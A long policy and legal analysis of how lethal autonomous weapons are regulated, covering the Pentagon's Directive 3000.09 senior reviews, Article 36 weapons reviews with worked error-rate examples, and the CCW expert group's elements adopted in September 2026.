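The directive does not specify an acceptable failure rate. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and otherwise calls for "sufficient confidence". Its definition of failure says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the department does not have to choose the lowest possible risk.

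The directive leaves room for a trade-off between hitting the target and avoiding civilian vehicles. Suppose the search area holds one tank and 200 civilian vehicles, and the munition inspects each vehicle once in random order. With a loose setting, the software recognises the tank nine times in ten and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. With a strict setting, it recognises the tank six times in ten and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a tank. On the loose setting, the munition hits the tank in about 82% of flights and a civilian vehicle in about 10%. On the strict setting, it hits the tank in about 59% and a civilian vehicle in about 3%. An official could defend either setting under the directive, since the text does not specify how much military benefit justifies the extra risk to civilians. The law on proportionality still applies to each attack.

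### Two senior reviews

Because the munition is autonomous and meant for attack, it needs unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

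| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgement** | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| **Time and area** | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| **People and objects that are not targets** | The design and planned use take account of the risks to them | No separate check |
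| **Failures** | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in use and surroundings |
| **Tests** | Plans exist | The tests cover realistic conditions and show that programmers can correct the software quickly |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review takes place before formal development, which starts only after the preliminary design review, or at an equivalent milestone in the largest programmes. A company can therefore build and fly prototypes before any of the three officials sees the project. The second review is harder to avoid because "fielding" means any operational use, however the department bought the weapon. The army would need approval before it sent even a small batch of prototypes to a war.

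An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. The army would need both reviews again if it later adapted the munition to attack lorries, adapted it to work in towns or changed its algorithms, and the new version differed "substantially" from the approved one. A service can ask the working group whether a weapon needs senior approval, but the directive does not require it to, so in a doubtful case the service that wants the weapon may make the first judgement.

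### Exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
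- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The Phalanx gun falls into the second category as long as its crew can stop it. All three categories of autonomous weapon are limited to "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior review unless the department waives it. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to the ICRC's proposed ban on such weapons, but the reviewing officials can approve them.

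Weapons exempt from senior review must still undergo testing and legal review and meet the requirement on human judgement, and officials are supposed to document why each weapon qualifies for the exemption. Under the first category, if the department declares that it will use the munition only against tanks an operator has already picked, the munition avoids both senior reviews. A commander who then wants to send it on an open search must get senior approval, although the change may take only minutes.

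The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the officials who conduct them requests it. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the department to announce them. On a plain reading, a waiver removes the reviews and the checks in the table but leaves the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The service that wanted the weapon quickly would then carry out those duties without three senior officials checking its work.

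### What the public knows about the reviews

Very little is known about how the Pentagon applies the reviews. In October 2023, the defence news site DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not comment on reviews of any particular system. The question was becoming more pressing because the department had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones quickly. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected Replicator to force earlier choices about which weapons may act alone. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon was still saying little about this.

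No public record shows how many weapons have passed review, how many officials have rejected, or whether anyone has used the waiver. Few weapons may have needed review because the services keep within the exemptions, or reviews may be frequent and secret. If few have needed review, the directive may be making the services cautious, or the services may be classifying weapons in ways that avoid review. Congress has asked the department for periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, so some of its members may know more. The department could publish the number of reviews, rejections and waivers each year without naming any weapon, which would show whether reviews ever block one.

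### The directive as a model in Geneva

The Department of Defense presented the revision in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* as a sign of its commitment to being a transparent global leader. By then, American diplomats had been using the earlier text in the CCW for years. The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required controls that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2020, the American commentary on the guiding principles recommended the same three things to other states. The joint papers of 2022 and 2023 included similar measures on testing, training and unintended attacks.

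The directive supports the American position in two ways. It is evidence that a government can regulate autonomous weapons without a treaty. It also offers "judgment" as an alternative to "control", the word most other states prefer. Requiring control might rule out munitions that nobody can communicate with after launch, which the American wording can allow.

The directive has practical limits as a model for other countries. Almost any defence ministry can name three officials to approve a weapon, but far fewer have the test ranges and engineers to give those officials reliable test results. Other governments can copy the procedures, but they cannot learn from the outcomes because the Pentagon does not publish them.

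JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout British defence, from logistics software to weapons, and makes designated senior officers responsible for its ethical use. The American directive applies instead to weapons that act autonomously, whether or not they contain AI. A radar-guided gun with conventional software would therefore come under the directive but probably not under JSP 936, while an AI program that schedules lorry repairs would come under JSP 936 alone. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the two countries' wording and treats the policies as different but based on the same law. Like the directive, JSP 936 creates no obligation to other states.

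### Limits on use from outside the directive

The directive bans no class of weapon. Even a munition designed to find and kill soldiers could enter service if it passed its tests and legal review and the three officials approved it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The required tests and approval by named officials can stop a badly built weapon, but they give nobody grounds to reject a reliable, lawful weapon simply because it targets people.

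The United States issued the directive itself and can also loosen it. In a letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American and allied troops if the rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. These are good questions, but the order to update the directive does not by itself show that any of this will happen. The stated reason for the order, that AI is changing quickly, is also reasonable. Tan and CSIS both want new definitions, although Tan opposes a complete overhaul.

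Some in Washington would prefer a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to attack with lethal force. It concedes that autonomy has advantages when decisions must be fast or communications fail, but argues that they carry great risk. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today), but they would bind the Pentagon only if they became law.

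Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, also tried to set a limit by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and according to Arms Control Today, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary then ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's refusal as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, although a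 department can reject a supplier's conditions and still apply its own reviews. Anthropic's condition would have ruled out a fully autonomous munition that ran on Claude regardless of test results, even though three officials could approve one under the directive. But the condition covered only Anthropic's own models, so the Pentagon could have built the same munition with another company's software.

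## Legal review of new weapons

Most other countries have a treaty duty to conduct the legal review that the American directive requires. No other operational rule has as much support in the CCW debate, and both the 2019 guiding principles and the GGE's 2023 report include it. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Natalia Jevglevskaja found evidence of review procedures in only about twenty states worldwide, although she recalls that a newcomer to the GGE's March 2019 meeting might have thought that most of the states there reviewed their weapons conscientiously.

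### What Article 36 requires

During the drafting of Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some states proposed an international mechanism to judge whether new weapons were lawful. Few other states supported the idea, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), and the protocol left the judgement to each state.

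Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers every international rule that binds the reviewing state, from the protocol itself to human rights treaties, so two states bound by different rules can examine the same munition and correctly reach different answers.

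The terms "weapon", "means" and "method" cover more than the explosive itself. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a weapon includes the parts that are critical to an attack, so a review of the hypothetical loitering munition has to cover its camera and recognition software as well as its warhead. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects how well a force can attack. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs as means because they suggest people and buildings as targets, although people make the final decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a similar program. A "method" is a general way of using a weapon, such as sending out drones in swarms. An army that had reviewed the munition only for use on its own would need another review before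 using it in a coordinated swarm.

The duty begins when a state first studies a weapon, though an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. In practice, reviews typically take place near the end of an acquisition, which leaves little opportunity to improve the design, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study.

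### Who has to review

Around 2021, when Jevglevskaja was writing, the protocol had 174 parties, including Russia and China. The 22 states outside it included the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. Some of these states make or export autonomous weapons. Damian Copeland's *A Functional Approach* (Lieber Institute, 2024) cites a UN panel's report that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked convoys with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone.

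Customary law could fill this gap, because it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Supporters of a customary duty can point to the protocol's many parties and to an earlier version of the duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an older Red Cross article that went online in 2017, holds that Article 36 was "not new law" and only codified a duty to carry out existing rules in good faith.

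Buchan sees two problems with inferring a customary duty to review weapons from the number of parties to the protocol. Most parties probably do not review their weapons, which makes it doubtful that they feel bound to. The practice of states outside the protocol would be better evidence, but researchers know of only two that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States treats its reviews as policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not say that custom requires them.

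A better argument relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. The ICRC, Buchan, and Goussac and Liivoja all derive a duty of review from it, since a government that fields a munition without checking whether anyone can use it lawfully has skipped a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan considers this duty narrower than Article 36 because it covers only IHL and applies only before a weapon enters service, rather than from the first study. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that it is also broader in one respect, because its wording isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use. It could therefore require a state to review a munition again if its behaviour changed in service. The argument is persuasive, but the United States and Israel have not conceded that any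 treaty or customary rule obliges them to conduct reviews.

### Reviewing the hypothetical munition

Article 36 prescribes no method for reviewing the munition an army wants to buy, so a standing committee or a single official can carry out the review. Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes four usual steps. Reviewers decide whether the item needs a review, look for specific bans, apply the general prohibitions on weapons, and then consider any stricter national policy.

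Lawyers reviewing a new munition start from the army's description of it and its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every way a soldier might misuse it, so the description can strongly affect the result. If the army writes that the munition will attack tank columns on open steppe, the lawyers may never ask about towns. A careful reviewer would turn the army's assumption into a written condition.

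The lawyers then look for treaties that bind their state and ban or restrict this kind of weapon. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so they check the munition's other features. If it scattered cluster submunitions, a party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to reject it, while a country outside that convention might approve it.

If no specific ban applies, two general prohibitions remain. The munition must not be of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, and it must not be indiscriminate by nature. An ordinary anti-tank warhead should pass the first test. The second test is whether an army can direct the munition at a specific military objective at all, which depends partly on the recognition software.

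Lawyers disagree about whether a review should also apply the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties do not cover a case. If these were independent standards, a reviewer might have to reject a weapon that selects people as targets, however accurate it was. Buchan believes that state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. On his view, an Article 36 review would not lead to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people unless a government had already adopted one in its national policy.

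Throughout the review, the lawyers need evidence such as test results, computer models, technical specifications and an account of how engineers trained the software. They don't have to be engineers, but they must understand this material well enough to question it. Buchan doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could do so for complex AI.

Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", reviewers can attach conditions as well as approve or reject a weapon. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the first set of conditions, and the army can write that checklist into its rules of engagement.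 For the munition, the reviewer might require daylight, ground without snow and a distance of several kilometres from any town. These conditions limit use, so an operational procedure can create normative rules. But the rules apply only within one army, and its government can usually keep them secret.

Changes to a weapon or to a state's legal obligations can require a new review. Belgium reviews a weapon again after any modification that alters its function, even one that only adds an accessory, according to an ICRC account of a 2016 event. The UK government (2016) promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, while the Australian Department of Defence requires one for "materially modified" weapons. According to Buchan, a state must also review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change. If governments adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons,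 each state that joined would have to re-examine its existing munitions.

### When software identifies the target

Traditional reviews mostly leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to commanders, who know the circumstances of each attack. Soldiers choose what to fire a shell at, so a lawyer reviewing the shell mainly needs to know whether they can aim it lawfully. For an autonomous munition, the lawyer must also judge the software that identifies the target.

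Copeland therefore proposes adding a "functional review" of the software. Reviewers would list the rules that govern each targeting task and decide what standard of compliance the law requires. They would obtain performance data and test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They would settle how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for its use. For the munition, they might allow the software to recognise tanks but require the commander to assess proportionality for the whole search area before launch. Australia added this step to its internal guide and in March 2024 planned to trial it over the next 12 to 24 months.

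The reliability of a legal review depends on the quality of the tests. If engineers cannot explain how the software recognises tanks, a good test record may be what Buchan calls "more luck than judgement". The software might have learned to recognise the churned mud around the test tanks, and would then miss a tank on a paved road. An enemy can also exploit the software's weaknesses, for instance by altering a school bus so that it is classified as a military transport vehicle. Buchan holds technical experts responsible for satisfying the lawyers. If they cannot, the lawyers may have to limit the weapon to defence or to stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it.

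The manufacturer often holds the information that would resolve these doubts. Goussac and Liivoja note that trade secrets, liability concerns and a shortage of expertise can keep this information from reviewers, although the state remains responsible for the review. An army would do well to secure access to test data in the purchase contract, since it has more bargaining power before it pays.

### How a good test score can mislead

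Even accurate test results can be misleading. Suppose the munition's software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other objects for tanks. The engineers tested it on equal numbers of tanks and other objects, but tanks are much rarer where the army wants to use it. The table shows the average results in each setting.

| | Objects | Tanks among them | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share correct |
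|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 1,000 | 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| Small search area | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Large search area | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

The software performs equally well in all three settings. However, the large area contains 990 objects that are not tanks, which might include rocks, wrecks and civilian vehicles. The software misidentifies 1% of these, or about ten, as tanks, so about half of all identifications there are false. If the munition inspects the objects in random order, the chance that it attacks something other than a tank is about one in two in the large area and less than one in ten in the small one.

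To reach 91% in the large area, the software would have to mistake no more than about one object in 1,100 for a tank, an eleventh of its current rate. A reviewer can achieve the same share immediately by limiting the search to places like the small area.

International law sets no maximum error rate, so the table alone cannot show whether an attack would be lawful. A reviewer could approve the munition on condition that recent reconnaissance shows at least one tank for every ten objects in the search area. The commander would have to check this before launch. Because traffic can change during the flight, the reviewer would probably also want a shorter search.

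Bad weather could still undermine this condition. If snow raised the rate of false identifications to 5%, the 90 other objects in the small area would produce 4.5 of them. About a third of the identifications there would be false, even though the commander had met the condition on the number of tanks.

### Updates and learning

Goussac and Liivoja report that armed forces increasingly obtain AI as a service, and that suppliers update and retrain it while it is in use. This makes it harder to decide when a reviewed weapon has become a new one. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it attacks enemy networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia's guide instead extends reviews across an autonomous weapon's whole life. Copeland divides them into three stages: legal advice to the designers,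 a decision on legality before use in armed conflict, and monitoring in service.

Buchan's test works well for changes whose effects are obvious in advance. With recognition software, an army may not know whether an update is material until it has tested it. Suppose an update raises the share of tanks the munition recognises from 95% to 97%, but also raises the share of other objects it mistakes for tanks from 1% to 2%. The manufacturer could accurately report better recognition of tanks, even though the average number of false identifications in the small area would double from 0.9 to 1.8. A workable rule would be to repeat the original tests after every update and return the munition to the lawyers if any result fell outside the range they had approved. The lawyers would then not have to conduct a full review of each minor correction.

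The rule would not work for a munition that learned in flight, because the software that chose the target would differ from the version engineers had tested. A reviewer could require the army to disable learning during operations, or reject the weapon if that was impossible. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, also from the Lieber Institute, suggests that reviews of evolving cyber weapons can guide decisions about when learning systems need another review.

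### Rare, self-judged and secret

In 2006 the ICRC reported that nine states had confirmed to it that they had a review mechanism. SIPRI wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure, and 2019 estimates of the number that did ranged from fifteen to twenty. Around 2021, Jevglevskaja counted at least twenty: the ICRC's nine, four whose reviewers she interviewed, and seven that had described their reviews or affirmed compliance in CCW discussions. Eighteen of the twenty were parties to the protocol, which is about a tenth of all its parties.

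These figures are rough. Russia, Italy and Finland are on Jevglevskaja's list because they said in the CCW that they complied, which does not show how well they review weapons. Other states may conduct reviews without announcing them, or rely on their allies' reviews. In 2026, Buchan still cited a 2019 figure of "fewer than 20", so there may be no better recent count.

The states that do review new weapons assess their own compliance. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that nobody can hold a state to account under Article 36, that reviews depend on good faith, and that states need not disclose the results. The defence ministry that wants a weapon may also write its description, run the tests and employ the lawyers who review it. According to Jevglevskaja, China and Brazil have doubted that reviews are very useful for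 autonomous weapons, and India has been sceptical of reviews generally. At a CCW meeting in 2016, some delegations saw limited value in national reviews without common international standards.

States have legitimate reasons to keep the results of weapons reviews secret, since a list of the conditions in which a munition fails would help an enemy. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state can still build confidence by explaining when it conducts reviews and which standards it applies. They consider this especially important because military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. But outsiders cannot tell from a published procedure whether a state's lawyers have ever rejected a weapon or imposed a condition that a commander opposed.

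Governments have exchanged information about their review procedures for years. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide, as extracted in the ICRC casebook, parties to the protocol can ask to be informed about each other's procedures. Fourteen states compared their practice at a British forum in 2015, and SIPRI published descriptions of nine national procedures in 2017. In 2020 France proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. Australia has since convened expert meetings on autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Officials presented their national practices at the Geneva meeting, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

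The first Sydney meeting produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, starting from a study of what states had told the CCW about reviews between 2013 and 2023. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski report in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that states' positions had developed little over that period. States still differed over the nature of the obligation and how to carry it out.

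Such meetings can help a government that wants to review its weapons but has no experience with recognition software. They are less likely to influence governments that see no point in reviews, and Russia opposes a universal review procedure. The GGE's elements of September 2026 include wording on reviews, though Türkiye entered a reservation to that wording.

A common procedure could require every state to test for the same things, such as error rates by terrain and the effects of each update, but states would still have to decide which results to accept. One lawyer might approve the munition for the large search area because the tanks there threaten a city, while another might reject it because half of its identifications are false. Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential but insufficient" for this reason. Reviewers apply existing law, but they cannot settle how much human involvement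 the law should require or which uses states should prohibit. Article 36 (2016), the campaign group named after the rule, reported that the ICRC had warned against leaving such questions "solely" to national reviews.

States could at least find out how far their standards differ without revealing secrets. Each could give its lawyers the same hypothetical munition and test data, then compare the conditions the lawyers would attach.

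## The elements agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the GGE adopted a set of elements by consensus. They cover what counts as an autonomous weapon, which uses are unlawful, what people have to decide or control, how armed forces should test these weapons, and who is accountable for the results. One paragraph deals with legal review. The group did not decide whether the elements would become part of a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

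### Three years of drafts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, circulated the first rolling text in July 2024. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, with informal consultations in between. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. By the group's last day, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

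The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, is a good baseline because it came before the final year of bargaining. According to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft report on 7 July and circulated further suggestions on 11 August. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, he presented a revised report.

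The paragraph numbers changed with each draft. The measures on human control were in paragraph 36 in July, 38 in August, 37 on 3 September and 36 again on the last evening. A delegate who praised "paragraph 36" on Tuesday may therefore have meant different text from the paragraph 36 that the group adopted on Friday. The table combines the chair's outlines of the contents with the paragraph numbers that Türkiye cited a few hours before adoption.

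| Paragraph | Content | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | What counts as a LAWS | Scope | Descriptive |
| 26–30 | IHL applies, and its duties fall on states and people | Existing law | Statement of law |
| 31 | No use of weapons that are unlawful by nature | Limit on use | "Must" |
| 32 | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Limit on use | "Must" |
| 33 | No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Limit on use | Prohibition |
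| 34 | Use only in line with the law of armed conflict | Limit on use | "Must" |
| 35 | Control and human judgement | Limit on use and life cycle | "Needed" |
| 36 | Measures for exercising them | Mostly limits on use | Disputed |
| 37 | Legal reviews | Life cycle | "Must", within each state's own obligations |
| After 37 | Testing, training, predictability, bias | Life cycle | "Should" in the drafts |
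| 41, 42 and nearby | Responsibility, investigation | Accountability | "Must" in 41 and 42 |

Delegations argued over these verbs. The chair explained on 3 September that some would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" could weaken duties that states already have. Both sides could accept "must" because a government could read it as describing existing law.

### Which weapons count

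Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally, without intervention by its operator. The chair called this a working characterization.

The simpler first draft, as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered any weapon system that could select and engage a target after activation without further intervention by a human operator. By November 2024 the system had to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The December 2025 draft required the system to identify, select and engage a target. Suppose a scout marks eight vehicles on a road as tanks and the hypothetical loitering munition chooses which of them to hit. The munition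 selects a target but does not identify one, so both 2024 versions cover it and the December 2025 version arguably does not. Reaching Critical Will's list of documents shows that the chair also rewrote this part twice in two days in September 2025.

The words "is capable of" make the category wide. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair read the group's working understandings into the record before the adoption. Under these, whether a system falls into the category depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. This rules out a test like India's, which would have covered only weapons designed for use against people.

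A munition might have two settings, one in which an operator confirms each target and another in which it attacks the first armoured vehicle it recognises. Under paragraph 25, it is a LAWS even if the army that owns it only ever uses the first setting. The Pentagon's directive also considers intended use, so the same munition could count as semi-autonomous if its manual said to use only the first setting.

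The chair applied the same reasoning to lethality. The adopted main sentence mentions loss of life, which the December draft's did not. On the chair's understanding, it still covers a munition that destroys an empty lorry, because the munition could have killed a driver. A jammer that can only disable electronics would presumably not be covered.

The category also includes weapons that few states want to restrict, such as a ship's defensive gun whose automatic mode could kill the pilot of an attacking aircraft. The December draft allowed for this by leaving open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye noted on the last evening that paragraph 25(c) still leaves room for future understandings.

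People nearly always give a weapon some guidance, so the group also had to decide how much guidance takes it out of the category. Under the adopted text, a system still counts as a LAWS if people only specify a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The text also refers to a "specific group of targets", which the chair recorded as meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the system decides which objects within a class to attack, it is still a LAWS.

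This is nearly the same line that the United States draws between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so six tanks that a drone has just filmed in a wood would count as a specific group.

But the two understandings are hard to reconcile. The munition launched at the six tanks can still conduct an open search, so it is a LAWS under the capability test, yet the sentence on specific groups seems to exclude it for that attack. The chair said that the sentences should be read together and consistently, which leaves a military lawyer unsure which one prevails. No delegation disputed his account when he invited comments, which allowed the meeting to continue but is weak evidence that governments agree on the answer.

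In an article for EJIL: Talk!, Sari sees a similar problem in "operating together". Earlier versions required functional integration, and a 2026 draft still used the phrase "functionally integrated technological components" (quoted in Sari 2026, a separate paper on target selection). Under that wording, a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station would not have been part of the system, because the battery can fire without the data.

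The new wording is looser. One unit's drone may film a column, a program at headquarters may pick out a vehicle, and another unit's munition may strike it. The next attack may use different sensors and programs for the same tasks. Sari points out that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon, and that a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Parties to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. The chair had told the group on 31 August that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. His later statement on capability makes Sari's reading more plausible because it rules out the easiest reply, which is that designers never meant the sensor for this purpose.

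### What the text prohibits

The rules on use begin with three prohibitions. In the December wording, armed forces may not use autonomous weapons that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. They may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. They also may not direct one at civilians or civilian objects. By the last evening, at least the first two prohibitions used "must" instead of "It is prohibited".

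The second prohibition, in paragraph 32, is the main gain over the GGE's 2023 report, which had no condition on predictability because it needed consensus. Paragraph 31 doesn't prohibit a munition that an army can lawfully use on empty steppe, but paragraph 32 could prohibit a commander from launching that munition over snow if engineers had tested it only in summer. The ICRC's August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes this prohibition among the provisions that states had to keep. The ICRC also considers the prohibition an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, which helps explain why governments that reject new law could accept it.

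States disagreed about which law paragraph 34, on lawful use in general, should cite. The July draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Israel wanted to mention only IHL, to avoid bringing in obligations from other bodies of law. Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted the broader phrase because autonomous weapons also raise questions of state responsibility, and Bangladesh added human rights and international criminal law. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and on 3 September the chair aligned the paragraph with the convention's preamble, which uses similar language. Norway had said that it understood the American wording to include human rights law as far as it applies in armed conflict. Police use in peacetime falls outside that wording, although the ICRC warns that police forces might also use autonomous weapons built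 to attack people.

The ICRC asked in August for two further limits. One would have banned weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the mine protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The chair's 3 September list of changes included neither limit.

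States had been closer to the second limit nine months earlier. Under the December draft, they were to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC read this as a limit to objects that are military by nature, although "military objects" could also mean anything an army may lawfully attack at the time. The provision had been removed by July. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Without the limit, an army may program an autonomous weapon to look for such buses, subject to the ordinary rules of IHL.

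### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

The most visible deletion was the December draft's paragraph under which states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. A state could keep or acquire the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards.

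The paragraph is normative because it prohibits a whole category of weapon, and operational because it applies to factories, arsenals and export offices long before anyone plans an attack.

Delegations had raised practical objections on 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia said it could accept the paragraph if later negotiations worked out the exceptions for countermeasures. Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" clauses in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, or to set a new standard with undefined limits. The chair removed the paragraph the next morning. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall", that "should" could weaken existing obligations, and that future negotiations could return to the subject. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the decision that day. Armenia would have liked the text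 to cover irresponsible transfers and weapons that end up in the wrong hands.

If lawyers conclude that the munition cannot tell a tank from a tractor in any conditions, paragraph 31 bars its use. Without the deleted paragraph, however, the elements do not expressly stop the manufacturer from completing the order, or the government from selling its stock to a country that never reviews weapons. The buyer would also be barred from using the munition, but it would first have to discover the fault. Other law might prevent the sale, but the consensus text is still narrower on this point than the American-led draft articles of 2023, whose three bans applied from the design stage.

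A weaker link to design and development remained in the draft of 3 September. The December text had ended its rules on use by requiring states to take them into account at those stages. The chair kept a version of this paragraph but reworded it to make clear what it did not cover.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

An early rolling text would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025 the text had replaced this prohibition with a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. The chair's August suggestions moved context into a separate paragraph and reversed the two nouns, making the phrase "control and human judgment". The adopted text keeps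 this order.

In the old order, "human" applied to both nouns, but in the new one it clearly applies only to judgement. Some governments wanted the change for this reason, and others objected to it for the same reason.

According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel disliked the old phrase because it could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain supported the new order because direct human action is only one of many ways armies control weapons. For example, a geographic limit in a munition's software controls where the munition flies without anyone steering it.

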